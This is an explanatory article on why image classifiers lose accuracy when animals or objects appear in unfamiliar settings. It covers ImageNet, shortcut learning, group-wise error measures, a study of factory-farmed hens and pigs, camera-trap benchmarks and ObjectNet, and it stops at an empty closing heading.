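# Image classifiers and unfamiliar settings: why accuracy falls when an animal or object appears in a new context

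## What is contextual shift in image classification?

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, such as "hog", "daisy" or "school bus". It learns to do this from photographs that people have labelled. Contextual shift is a difference between the surroundings in which a kind of object appears in those training photographs and the surroundings in which it appears when the classifier is used. Accuracy often falls when the surroundings change, even though the kind of object is the same.

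Cows are the standard example of contextual shift. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the five most confident tags that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, gave each of three cow photographs. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the tags included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no mention of an animal. The tags for a third photograph, also by the water, included "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens, and "cow" may have been the sixth tag for the beach photograph. Beery and colleagues call this kind of evidence anecdotal. But the photographs do isolate context (or setting), which is everything in an image other than the object to be named, including the background, the lighting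 and nearby objects.

### Training, ImageNet and the same-source test

An image classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. It turns an image's pixels into a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. During training, a second formula, the loss, assigns each answer a penalty, which is large when the correct class scored low. The training procedure adjusts the values a little at a time to reduce the average penalty. This is called empirical risk minimisation. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as choosing, from all the rules h that the model can express, the one that minimises (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the i-th of n training images and yᵢ is its label. Every image has equal weight in this sum, and no term depends on which part of the image led to the right answer.

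Much of the research on the subject uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. Most papers use the name for the version its makers prepared for a yearly competition, with a list of 1,000 classes that has stayed fixed since 2012. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers searched for the class names on Flickr and search engines, in several languages, and then paid online workers to confirm that each photograph contained the object. That left 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, as well as hog, hen, ram and ox, but not cow. Each photograph's label names one object and omits the setting, such as whether a hog stood in a field or in a shed.

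The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. It is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Researchers nearly always compute it on images from the same source as the training images, which hides the drop in accuracy when an object appears in a new context.

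Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show why with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated the class, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules would have solved the original problem: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). All three would score perfectly on a test with the original arrangement, so even a perfect score would not show which rule the network had learned. The location rule is an example of a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar data but fails when the association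 it depends on breaks.

The same reasoning applies to photographs, with hogs on grass in place of stars at the top right. If most hogs in the training set are outdoors, most hogs in a test set from the same source are too, so a model that relies partly on the grass loses almost no accuracy on that test set.

ImageNet's training and evaluation images come from the same source only roughly. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that the dataset's makers gathered the evaluation images up to three years after the training images, with visible effects. In the validation set, 34 of the 50 pictures labelled "planetarium" show one building in Buenos Aires. The same building appears many times in the training set, so a model could score 68% on the class just by recognising it. A looser match between training and test images therefore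 does not by itself test whether a model can handle new contexts.

In 2011 the competition's organisers added a task in which the program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues say that its purpose was to test whether algorithms learn the object's own appearance and not its surroundings. This is only a partial check, because a model can locate the animal correctly and still use the grass around it when choosing the name.

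### A definition in terms of probability

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give a definition that makes the idea exact. They break the probability of any labelled photograph into three factors:

p(class, context, image) = p(class) × p(context | class) × p(image | context, class)

An image can be modeled as the result of three steps: choosing a kind of animal, then a place for it, then a particular picture of that animal in that place. In its pure form, contextual shift changes only the second step, which determines how often each kind of animal appears in each place. If 5% of the hogs in the training photographs are indoors, then p(indoors | hog) = 0.05. On a factory farm, where housing is intensive and mostly indoors, the figure may be close to 1. The correct label is still "hog", and hogs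 in barns look the same as before, but they are much more common.

A change of context can make a classifier less accurate than random guessing. Puli and colleagues use cows and penguins as an example, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose half the animals are cows and half are penguins, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the penguins on snow. A rule based only on the ground is right 95% of the time. If the habitats are swapped, it is right 5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also prove, for a simple numerical case, that the best possible predictor under the training conditions can do worse under the new ones than a predictor that ignores its input.

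Their definition requires that every context has some chance of occurring with every class, but many practical cases break that condition. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, built a large collection of photographs for studying changes in context, sorted by what else is in them (cat with sink, cat with fence, dog beside a bench). *HSFM* (2026) uses a test made from this collection in which the training set has cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, while the test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all on shelves, where no training animal appears. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) treats such unseen values as a separate kind of shift from a correlation that breaks. An engineer can make fifty hogs in barns count for more in training, but only if the training set contains some to reweight. Both kinds of shift count as contextual shift here.

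*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes spurious correlation from attribute imbalance. A spurious correlation exists when a context is much more common with one class than it is in general, as when hogs stand on grass and the other animals mostly don't. Attribute imbalance exists when a context is merely rare within a class. If 95% of the images of every animal showed it on grass, grass would not help a model tell a hog from a sheep. The model would still have few images of hogs in barns to learn from, and might do badly on them for that reason alone. A fall in accuracy indoors therefore does not by itself show that a model was using grass as evidence. Real collections often have both problems at once.

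### Changes that are not contextual shift

Class frequencies, the first factor p(class), can change while each class keeps its usual surroundings. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the example of celebrity portraits in which blond people make up 15% of the training images and a larger share of the test images. Photos from a hog farm will include more hogs than a random sample of web images, which can change overall accuracy even if every hog is on grass.

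Blur, noise and similar damage alter the last factor, because they change the picture that a hog in a field yields. Liang and Zou distinguish such artificial changes to the pixels from natural changes of surroundings. The distinction is clear when a researcher adds blur by computer, but less clear in a barn, where poor light is part of the setting by the definition above and also blurs pictures of moving animals.

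The object itself may differ as well. In ImageNet's training set, the class "canoe" is mostly canoes, but Kisel and colleagues found that its validation images show only kayaks. A model that fails on those images was tested on a different kind of boat, and the label was arguably wrong too. The same problem arises with farm animals if the indoor animals differ in breed or age group from the outdoor ones.

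Some photographs fit none of the model's classes. The model should then decline to answer, which is a separate skill with its own tests. One of these, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), starts from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that annotators, on a second look, could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. New classes can easily be mistaken for contextual shift. An ImageNet model has no "cow" class, so anyone who tests it on dairy cows must decide whether "ox" counts as correct. If it doesn't, the test will record errors that have nothing to do with the setting.

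### Groups, gaps and error rates

To measure contextual shift, researchers divide the test images into groups, each containing all the images of one class in one context, such as hogs indoors.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of hogs, 950 outdoors and 50 indoors. A model correctly identifies 98% of the outdoor hogs, which is 931 photographs, and 40% of the indoor hogs, which is 20. Its overall accuracy is 951 out of 1,000, or 95.1%, which looks good. The context gap, meaning accuracy on a class in familiar contexts minus accuracy on the same class in unfamiliar ones, is 98 − 40 = 58 percentage points.

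Overall accuracy barely reflects how well the model does indoors. It would have been 93.1% if the model had missed every indoor hog and 98% if it had done as well indoors as outdoors, a difference of only about five points. If the proportions were reversed, with 50 hogs outdoors and 950 indoors, the same model's accuracy would be 42.9%.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 40%. *NeuronTune* (2025) writes it as the minimum of the accuracies over all groups in the test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, provide a real parallel to the hogs. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, in such a way that only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. A standard model with ordinary training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst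 group. It had classified all the training images correctly, the rare combinations included, so its training record gave no warning. (The 37 points between those two scores are not a context gap in the sense above, because the average already mixes familiar and unfamiliar settings.)

Both measures have weaknesses. Small groups give imprecise estimates. With 50 indoor hogs, a measured accuracy of 40% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 54%. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so if 5% of its hogs were indoors, that would be two or three photographs. A test containing only hogs can also mislead, because a model that always answers "hog" gets 100% in both groups and shows no gap. The groups therefore need to include other classes, and it helps to check precision, the share of images the model labels "hog" that really show one. Yang and colleagues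 found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision on the worst class, and advise against reporting worst-group accuracy alone.

Published results also differ in how they express a loss of accuracy. In the hog example, the error rate rises from 2% outdoors to 60% indoors, which is an increase of 58 percentage points, or 2,900% in relative terms. The relative figure depends heavily on the starting error rate. Error that rises from 0.2% to 0.6% has increased by 200%, though few users would notice the difference, while a rise from 30% to 60% is an increase of only 100% but means the model misses 30 more animals in every hundred. The two measures can even change in opposite directions. When Beery and colleagues tested classifiers on wildlife cameras in new locations, cropping each image to the animal cut the gap in error from 22.0 to 11.4 points but raised the relative increase from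 115% to 140%.

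## Do classifiers recognise factory-farmed animals less well than free-range ones?

The direct evidence on farmed animals comes from one experiment, in which all five classifiers did worse on animals in factory farms than on free-range animals, four of them by a wide margin. Thilo Hagendorff, Leonie Bossert, Tse Yip Fai and the philosopher Peter Singer ran it for *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), which argues more broadly that AI systems discriminate against animals. They collected 100 photographs each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs, then measured how often the five ImageNet models gave the right class, "hen" or "hog".

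### The models and their scores

The models were MobileNet, VGG16, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Vision Transformer. The first four date from 2014 to 2017 and are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image and combine the results over many layers. The Vision Transformer, from 2020, cuts the image into square patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Each model had 1,000 possible answers for each photograph, and only one counted as correct.

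For the four convolutional networks, accuracy on the free-range and factory-farm photographs differed by 21 to 46%. The Vision Transformer was the most accurate on both kinds of photograph, and a critic of the study described its gap as almost nil. Hagendorff and colleagues plot the accuracies in a chart but give only the range in their text, without saying which models or species had the smallest and largest differences.

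"21 to 46%" probably means percentage points. The ambiguity matters little, because if the figures were relative, a model that recognised 90% of the free-range animals would still have lost between 19 and 41 points.

Every model also scored higher on the free-range photographs than its base accuracy, which is its usual score on ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to including only photographs in which the animals were clearly visible and the main subject, which is often not the case in ImageNet. But base accuracy normally averages over all classes, and hens and hogs may be easier to recognise than most. Accuracy on ImageNet's own hen and hog images would have been a better baseline.

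It would also help to know which labels the models predicted when they were wrong. ImageNet has separate classes for "cock" and "wild boar", so a prediction could be very close to the right animal and still be marked wrong. It also has classes for "crate" and "chainlink fence", either of which could correctly describe something in a photograph of a barn. Accuracy counts these errors the same, even though a model that predicts "wild boar" has detected the animal and one that predicts "crate" may have missed it altogether.

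### How much of the gap could be chance?

With 100 photographs in each condition, a different selection would have given somewhat different scores. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ images, is:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose the model with the smallest of the four gaps recognised 90% of the free-range animals and 69% of the factory-farmed ones. (These accuracies are illustrative; only the 21-point difference comes from the study.) The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.0009 + 0.0021), or about 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 10 and 32 points. If the accuracies were 90% and 44%, a 46-point gap, the range would be about 35 to 57 points.

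The choice of 90% accuracy doesn't matter much, because the margin is at most 14 points for any two accuracies 21 points apart. Chance in the choice of photographs is therefore a poor explanation for any of the four large gaps. If the reported gaps combine hens and pigs, each condition had 200 photographs and the margin in the first example falls to about 8 points.

Samples of 100 are still rather small for finer comparisons than this. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, also used batches of 100 pictures, made by the image generator DALL-E 3. In one batch, 60% of the dairy farm pictures showed cows indoors, with a 95% interval of 50% to 70%. That much uncertainty would make it hard to rank the four convolutional networks, or to tell whether recognition falls more for hens than for pigs.

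The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent, and photographs of factory farms may not be, because one investigator can take dozens of pictures in the same shed. If each set of 100 came from 20 farms, with five pictures from each, and the correlation between correct answers within a farm was 0.3, the margin would grow from 11 points to about 16. A 21-point gap would still be distinguishable from zero, but the true gap could be as small as 5 points.

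For a similar reason, the five models' results are not independent. All five classified the same 400 photographs, so a batch of unusually difficult barn pictures would have lowered several scores at once.

### Do training sets show farm animals mostly outdoors?

Hagendorff and colleagues blame the training data. They argue that popular image collections show cows, pigs and chickens mainly in free-range settings, while most of these animals live in crowded factory farms. Models trained on these collections have therefore learned "to correctly perceive a myth, but not reality". The researchers suggest that indoor pictures are scarce because the industry keeps its sheds out of public view and because "ag-gag" laws, which penalise undercover filming on farms, make it harder for journalists and activists to get realistic footage.

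This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a count. One figure shows a few photographs for each of six labels: cattle, pigs and chickens from Open Images, cows from COCO, and hogs and hens from ImageNet. (Open Images and COCO are two other large collections of labelled photographs.) A few pictures can't show what share of a class is outdoors, especially when they were chosen to illustrate a point. ImageNet averages about 1,280 training images per class, so one person could sort all the hen and hog photographs in a few days, but no one seems to have published such a count.

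Hagendorff and colleagues report that the hog class consists mostly of free-range pigs, but that many of its images show pigs that are dead, covered in blood or being dismembered. Even an exact count of the outdoor images would therefore not be enough to work out how many images of pigs in barns a model was trained on, because the rest would also include slaughter and other scenes.

The nearest thing to a count comes from Sheng and colleagues, who went through 8,000 COCO captions that OpenAI had used to evaluate DALL-E 3 and found 93 that involved cows or cattle. Of these, 58 (62%) described pastoral scenes, 6 (6%) described a few cows indoors in pens, and the other 29 described unusual situations, such as cows walking in the street. Pigs appeared in one caption, about cooking. This fits the claim that image collections lean heavily towards pasture, but captions often leave out the setting,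 and the five models were trained on ImageNet, not COCO. The 2022 test also did not include cattle. Sheng and colleagues cite Hagendorff and colleagues for the broader claim about ImageNet, so their paper adds no independent support for it.

Work on image collections in general offers some indirect support. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* compares three large collections and reports that YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr (also one of ImageNet's sources), emphasises outdoor and natural scenes. The comparison did not cover farm animals specifically, but people who upload holiday pictures probably photograph more pigs at petting zoos than in sheds.

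The share of farmed animals kept indoors varies by country. According to Sheng and colleagues, fewer than 3% of lactating dairy cows in the United States have access to pasture, and 98 to 99% of American pigs have no access to the outdoors. About 95% of pigs in Spain and 90% in Australia live indoors. In New Zealand, however, 99% of dairy cows have access to pasture, so a classifier trained on cows in green fields would be well suited to a dairy farm there. Hagendorff and colleagues write that 99% of farmed birds live on factory farms, but the estimate they cite covers only the United States. The mismatch between training pictures and farms is therefore likely to be large for pigs in industrialised countries, while for other animals it depends on where they are farmed.

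### Are barns just harder?

In a comment published in the same journal, a computer-vision researcher offered a different explanation, that barns may simply be harder places to recognise anything. Outdoors, most of the light comes from one distant source, the sun, while indoors there are often several lamps close to the animals and more light bounces off the walls. He also thought it reasonable to suppose that pictures from factory farms have more varied background clutter and more objects or other animals blocking part of the view. He offered no measurements and accepted that someone would have to check whether the two settings differ in difficulty, but he objected that the researchers had drawn their conclusion without checking.

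Even if this objection is right, accuracy still falls when the context changes, because light and clutter are part of the context. The objection is about the reason for the fall. If pigs in barns are hard to recognise because the model has seldom seen them, a model trained on equal numbers of pigs in barns and pigs in fields should do about equally well on both. If barns are inherently harder, some of the gap would remain. The 2022 experiment included no such model, so it can't separate the two effects.

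The rule for choosing photographs answers part of the objection. If the animals in all 400 pictures were clearly visible and the main subject, the factory-farm set cannot have consisted largely of pigs hidden behind rails or hens in dark corners. But the people who chose the pictures judged what was "clearly visible" knowing what they expected to find, and they report no measure of visibility that would allow the two sets to be compared. A clearly visible hen can also be one of two hundred in the frame, and the rule does not control for differences in lighting.

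The Vision Transformer's tiny gap is consistent with both hypotheses. The critic counts it in his favour because this was the most sophisticated of the five models, and he reasonably expects a better model to cope better with difficult conditions. But a better model might also depend less on grass, as the rival hypothesis would predict. The transformer may also have had different training. Google first trained its widely used versions on a larger edition of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Hagendorff and colleagues do not specify which version they used, but if it was one of those, its training data may have included more farm pictures than the other four models' data did.

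The transformer's result does seem to rule out an extreme version of the objection, that the barn photographs are too dark or crowded for anyone to tell what they show. If one model can name the animals about as well in barns as in fields, the photographs contain enough information to name them, and the other four models failed to use it.

It is less clear that barns made no difference to the transformer, because the same effect produces a smaller gap in accuracy when a model is already very accurate. In the earlier example, a fall from 90% to 69% cuts the odds of a correct answer roughly fourfold, from 9 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. Suppose a stronger model gets 99% of the free-range animals right, and barns cut its odds by the same factor. Its accuracy indoors would be 96%. That 3-point gap is easy to dismiss, even though the model's errors would have quadrupled and barns would have affected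 both models equally as measured by odds. With 100 photographs in each condition, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the experiment could not have distinguished the gap from zero.

The four researchers responded to the criticism by arguing that the gap would be a moral problem even if harder viewing conditions caused it, but they provided no new measurements.

### What else differed between the photographs?

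The two sets of photographs may have differed in more than light, clutter and occlusion. Hagendorff and colleagues do not report matching the sets on any of the following.

| Factor | How it could have lowered accuracy on the factory-farm photographs | Part of the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Breed and age | Indoor animals may belong to commercial breeds, or be younger, than those in ImageNet's photographs | No |
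| Physical alterations | Farmers remove the tails of many indoor pigs | No |
| Crowding | Many overlapping bodies may hide the outline of any one animal | Yes |
| Camera | Undercover footage may be blurrier, darker or shot from stranger angles than a hobby photograph | Partly |
| Image source | Free-range pictures from the web could include some that were in ImageNet's training set | No |

Breed, age and physical alterations are features of the animal, not its setting. Sheng and colleagues note that pigs in the global north rarely have intact curly tails, since farmers usually remove them soon after birth. Other differences could be larger. Chickens raised for meat, called broilers, are young birds, so a photograph of a broiler shed may not show a "hen" in the strict sense. If some of the factory-farmed "hens" were broilers, a classifier's wrong answer might partly reflect the choice of label.

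The image source could also bias the comparison by making the free-range scores too high. The dataset's description does not give the source of the photographs. If the researchers found the free-range ones by searching the web, much as ImageNet's makers did, the models could have been trained on a few of them. Checking for duplicates would take little work.

Human accuracy is probably the most useful missing measurement. If volunteers had seen each photograph for a fraction of a second and typed what animal it showed, their scores would have given a rough measure of difficulty that did not depend on ImageNet. Lower scores on the barn pictures would support the explanation that those pictures are harder, and the size of the difference would suggest how much of the classifier's accuracy gap is due to difficulty. Equal scores on both sets would weaken that explanation, though people may cope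 with bad light better than a 2015 network does.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the test, on the original five models or on models from 2025 and 2026. This seriously limits the findings, because the four models with large gaps are about a decade old. Modern vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, train on far more varied pictures, so the 2022 figures can't be assumed to apply to them.

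Follow-up work on AI and animals has mostly tested moral attitudes in text rather than image recognition. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* examines how language models judge statements about the treatment of animals, and finds that they tend to devalue farmed animals. In Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, Tse, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 test, describes putting text questions to chatbots, including one in November 2025 about a man who poisons his neighbour's fish farm. A model could do badly on these tests and still recognise factory-farmed animals accurately in images.

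Sheng and colleagues provide some evidence about newer image models, though not about how well they recognise the animals. Hagendorff and colleagues had predicted that image generators trained on skewed collections would produce idealised farms. DALL-E 3 produced outdoor scenes 99% of the time when asked for "A pig farm", but OpenAI's system was using GPT-4 to rewrite the request first, often adding pastoral details. When Sheng and colleagues suppressed the rewriting, 96% of the pictures showed pigs indoors, behind metal railings and on concrete floors. OpenAI has not disclosed DALL-E 3's training data, but the model probably could not draw such scenes so readily if that data had contained almost none of them.

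The same study incidentally tested a vision-language model. GPT-4o sorted all 4,800 generated pictures into outdoor scenes, indoor scenes and others, and one of the researchers then checked every answer by eye and corrected 4.8% of them. This low error rate is encouraging, but GPT-4o was identifying the setting rather than the animal, and the pictures were artificial and showed only clean, healthy animals.

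In a more recent example of a real recognition task, *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compares descriptions of a crowded broiler shed by five models that take in images and produce text. Four mentioned chickens, one with the qualifier "or similar poultry". The fifth, VisPlay, described "a dense mass of white forms" and the "industrial scale of modern food production" without naming an animal. Its description evidently captured the farm but left out the birds, the reverse of what one would expect if an unfamiliar setting had caused the error. But this is one picture, in a paper meant to show off a new training method, and the literary style of VisPlay's description may have favoured "forms" over "chickens".

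A proper repeat would need more photographs than the original study, because current models are probably close to 100% accurate on animals outdoors. A researcher would need about 420 independent photographs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 99% to 96%.

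## How much accuracy is lost on other animals and objects in new places?

In the best-known test on wild animals, a classifier made about twice as many errors at new cameras as at the cameras where its training images were taken. Later tests have also found losses, but their size varies greatly with the cameras chosen and the scoring method. Wildlife cameras avoid two weaknesses of the hen and pig experiment. Heat or movement triggers the camera, so nobody chooses the pictures. Researchers can also randomly assign cameras to training or testing, so the new places should be no harder on average than the old ones.

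### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Biologists fix each camera trap in one spot, so it always photographs the same patch of ground, and a classifier can learn that patch along with the animals that cross it. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in one region, where the wildlife and vegetation were broadly the same. Experts had sorted the images into 15 classes of animal, some specific (coyote, bobcat) and some broader (bird), or marked them as empty.

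The researchers randomly chose nine cameras for the test in new places and one more to help decide when to stop training. The other ten cameras provided 13,553 training images from even-numbered days and 15,827 test images from odd-numbered days. A simpler split, with images before a certain date used for training and later ones for testing, created its own shift between the training and test images because the vegetation and the mix of animals changed with the seasons.

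Beery and colleagues started with an Inception-v3 network already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further on whole images and, separately, on images cropped to a box that online workers had drawn around the animal. The cameras take bursts of up to five frames, so the researchers also scored whole bursts. The most lenient method counted a burst as correct if the model got any frame right. The results below leave out empty frames. The last column, calculated from the error rates, shows how many times lower the odds of a correct answer were at new cameras.

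| Input | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras | Gap in points | Relative rise in error | Fall in odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% | 3.0 times |
| Cropped images | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% | 2.7 times |
| Whole images, any frame of a burst | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 | 92% | 2.3 times |
| Cropped images, any frame of a burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 118% | 2.3 times |

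(The paper's text gives the relative rise for cropped bursts as 92%, but in its table that figure belongs to whole images.)

Cropping roughly halved the gap, but it also cut the error by more than half at the known cameras, where the model had seen the background many times. A crop makes the task easier everywhere, since the animal fills the model's small square input instead of taking up a few pixels in one corner, and making a task easier tends to shrink an absolute gap. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that half the loss came from the background. The relative rise in error at new cameras was larger with crops, and the odds of a correct answer fell by about the same factor with or without them.

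Much of the loss must therefore come from what remains after cropping. The box includes some ground around the animal's legs. It also keeps the lighting, the camera's angle and the look of the picture, which differs between infrared and white-flash cameras. Poses can also be new, and the model labelled one bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. The mix of species is a less likely cause, because it was similar overall at the known and new cameras, although it varied a lot between individual cameras.

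A second experiment by Beery and colleagues suggests that finding an animal carried over to new places much better than naming it, so the new surroundings did not simply hide the animals. The team trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. On single frames, one detector's score fell from 77.1 out of 100 at known cameras to 70.2 at new ones. When it could use its most confident box from each burst of frames, it scored 84.8 at known cameras and 84.1 at new ones. The comparison with naming is loose because detection scores and classification errors are different measures.

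### Would more pictures have helped?

More pictures from the same ten cameras would probably not have helped much. The classifier of cropped images was right 80.6% of the time at new cameras when trained on a quarter of the training images, 83.0% when trained on half, and 83.4% when trained on all of them.

The paper's supplement also reports tests with one, two, three, five and ten training cameras. Performance at new cameras was stable beyond two. This is surprising if the model's problem is that it has memorised a few backgrounds, since more variety should then help, but ten cameras may be too few to show the benefit. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten. They did not test the more direct remedy of adding labelled images from the new sites.

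By one estimate, a class needs about 500 training images to reach a given error rate at cameras seen in training, and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new cameras. This twentyfold difference is rough because it comes from straight lines fitted to widely scattered points. On average, the lines explained only about a quarter of the variation.

The test at new cameras has a similar limit because its 23,275 images come from nine places, and frames from one burst are nearly identical. Nine other cameras could have given a noticeably different gap.

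Newer models do better on the same cameras, but they still lose accuracy. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, trained seven models on images from the known cameras, and accuracy fell by between 6 and 14 points at the new ones. The most accurate model, a wildlife version of OpenAI's vision-language model CLIP called WildCLIP, scored 91.7% at known cameras and 84.5% at new ones, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 15.5%. The 2018 network scored 91.9% and 80.4% on crops, so the improvement is all at the new cameras. Some of that improvement may be due to easier pictures, because Santamaria and colleagues first filtered the images with an automatic animal detector.

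### iWildCam: 323 cameras in several countries

*WILDS* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, includes a larger camera-trap test called iWildCam. The collection tests models on data from new places, times or users. iWildCam has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 classes, including "empty", which accounts for about a third of the images. The training set uses 243 cameras and the main test uses 48 others.

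The main score is macro F1. For each class, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of that class's images that the model finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over classes, so a rare cat counts as much as the ocellated turkey, which appears in 8% of the images. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor.

A ResNet-50 network with ordinary training scored 47.0 at known cameras and 31.0 at new ones, a loss of 16 points. Its average accuracy fell by only about four points, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The loss may fall mainly on rare species, with little change in accuracy on turkeys and empty frames.

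*WILDS* also sets aside 32 other new cameras for tuning. On these, the same network's accuracy was about 20 points lower than on the matching images from known cameras (62.7% against 82.5%), while macro F1 was only 11 points lower (37.4 against 48.8). This is partly because the 32 cameras happened to take fewer empty pictures, and partly because macro F1 averages over whichever species appear in each set, which can differ. The accuracy lost at new cameras was therefore either 4 or 20 points, depending on which set of new cameras was used, even though each set had dozens of cameras.

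*WILDS* also discusses how to tell whether accuracy falls because places are unfamiliar or because their images are harder to classify, the same problem that came up with the barns. The cleanest method is to test two models on the same images, one trained with images from the new places and one without. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues relied instead on the random assignment of cameras and left the stricter comparison to later work. They thought the fall in macro F1 was large enough that a drop would still appear under that comparison.

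*WILDS* deliberately selected datasets on which standard models did much worse after the shift and left out others on which they did not, so the size of its losses shouldn't be taken as typical.

Researchers still use iWildCam, but scores in different papers may come from different cameras. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which tests a method of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for one task), describes 323 training cameras and 91 test cameras. In the original benchmark, 323 is the total across all the sets. A recent score therefore can't be compared with the original 31.0 without checking which images it covers.

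### From the Serengeti to North America

Santamaria and colleagues also ran a harder test than using new cameras in the same region. They trained models on 230,971 images from Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap project in Africa, and tested them on images from Beery and colleagues' American cameras. One model, CLIP with a small trainable add-on called an adapter, correctly classified 84.8% of the animals in unseen Serengeti images but only 16.2% in the American ones.

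This fall of almost 69 points is much too large to blame on the setting alone, because the two datasets have different lists of animals. CLIP can still try to identify an animal that was not in the Serengeti training images by comparing the photograph with a written name or description (zero-shot classification). But a model that has never trained on labelled bobcats may fail to recognise them against any background. The 16.2% also comes from only the nine cameras that Beery and colleagues had used as new locations. The score was 27.5% at the ten others, which were just as new to a model trained on images from Africa.

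Plain CLIP, with no Serengeti training, scored 34.7% on the pictures where the adapted version scored 16.2%, so the African training had made the model considerably worse at recognizing American animals. When Santamaria and colleagues trained the same adapter on American images instead, it scored 69.1% at those nine cameras, although they were still new to it, so the pictures were not hopelessly difficult. This is close to the comparison that *WILDS* recommends, in which the test images stay fixed and only the training changes. The 53-point difference between African and American training still combines the effects of unfamiliar landscapes and unfamiliar species, which the experiment does not separate.

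WildIng, the researchers' own system, is designed to reduce the loss by using text descriptions. One AI model describes the animal in the photograph, and ChatGPT describes what each species looks like. The system compares the species descriptions with both the photograph and its description, then combines the results. The idea is that a description of an animal's coat or ears should stay the same when the landscape changes. WildIng scored 90.7% in the Serengeti, but in America it scored 50.1% at the ten cameras and 40.0% at the nine. Long-CLIP, the model it builds on, had scored 42.4% and 37.6% there without any Serengeti training. The gain at the nine cameras is only 2.4 points, not much more than the variation between training runs.

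### Household objects

The best-known test with everyday objects is *ObjectNet* (Barbu et al., 2019). ImageNet usually shows a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs are common. ObjectNet's photographs, which are meant only for testing, have random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so ImageNet models can be tested on those classes without further training.

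Performance was 40 to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. These are probably percentage points, since NASNet-A, a leading ImageNet model of the time, got 35.8% on ObjectNet, and such models scored roughly 80% on ImageNet. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that performance varied by 15% with the background, 20% with the rotation and 15% with the viewpoint. These figures add up to more than the whole drop, so they can't be separate shares of it. They suggest that background was one of several causes and had less effect than rotation, which makes a chair lying on its side hard for these models to recognize even in a living room.

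Critics have argued that part of the drop had another cause. According to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Barbu and colleagues tested the models on whole, cluttered scenes, although the models had learned from pictures of individual objects. If a photograph labelled "teapot" also shows a table and a mug, "mug" is a reasonable answer that the test marks wrong. An earlier version, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), concedes that many ImageNet pictures also contain several objects, and only speculates that ObjectNet's contain more. As with the barns, the objection is about the cause of the loss, and it weakens the case for blaming unusual backgrounds, angles or poses.

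Scores have since more than doubled. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Objectnet* leaderboard lists CoCa, a vision-language model, first with 82.7%, followed by two similar models at 82.5% and 82.3%. All three date from 2021 or 2022, so the list is probably out of date and today's best score may well be higher. It would be wrong to cite the 2019 drop as a description of current models. However, measuring how much accuracy CoCa still loses in the new settings would also require its score on ordinary photographs of the same 113 classes.

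### Do more accurate models also cope better with new settings?

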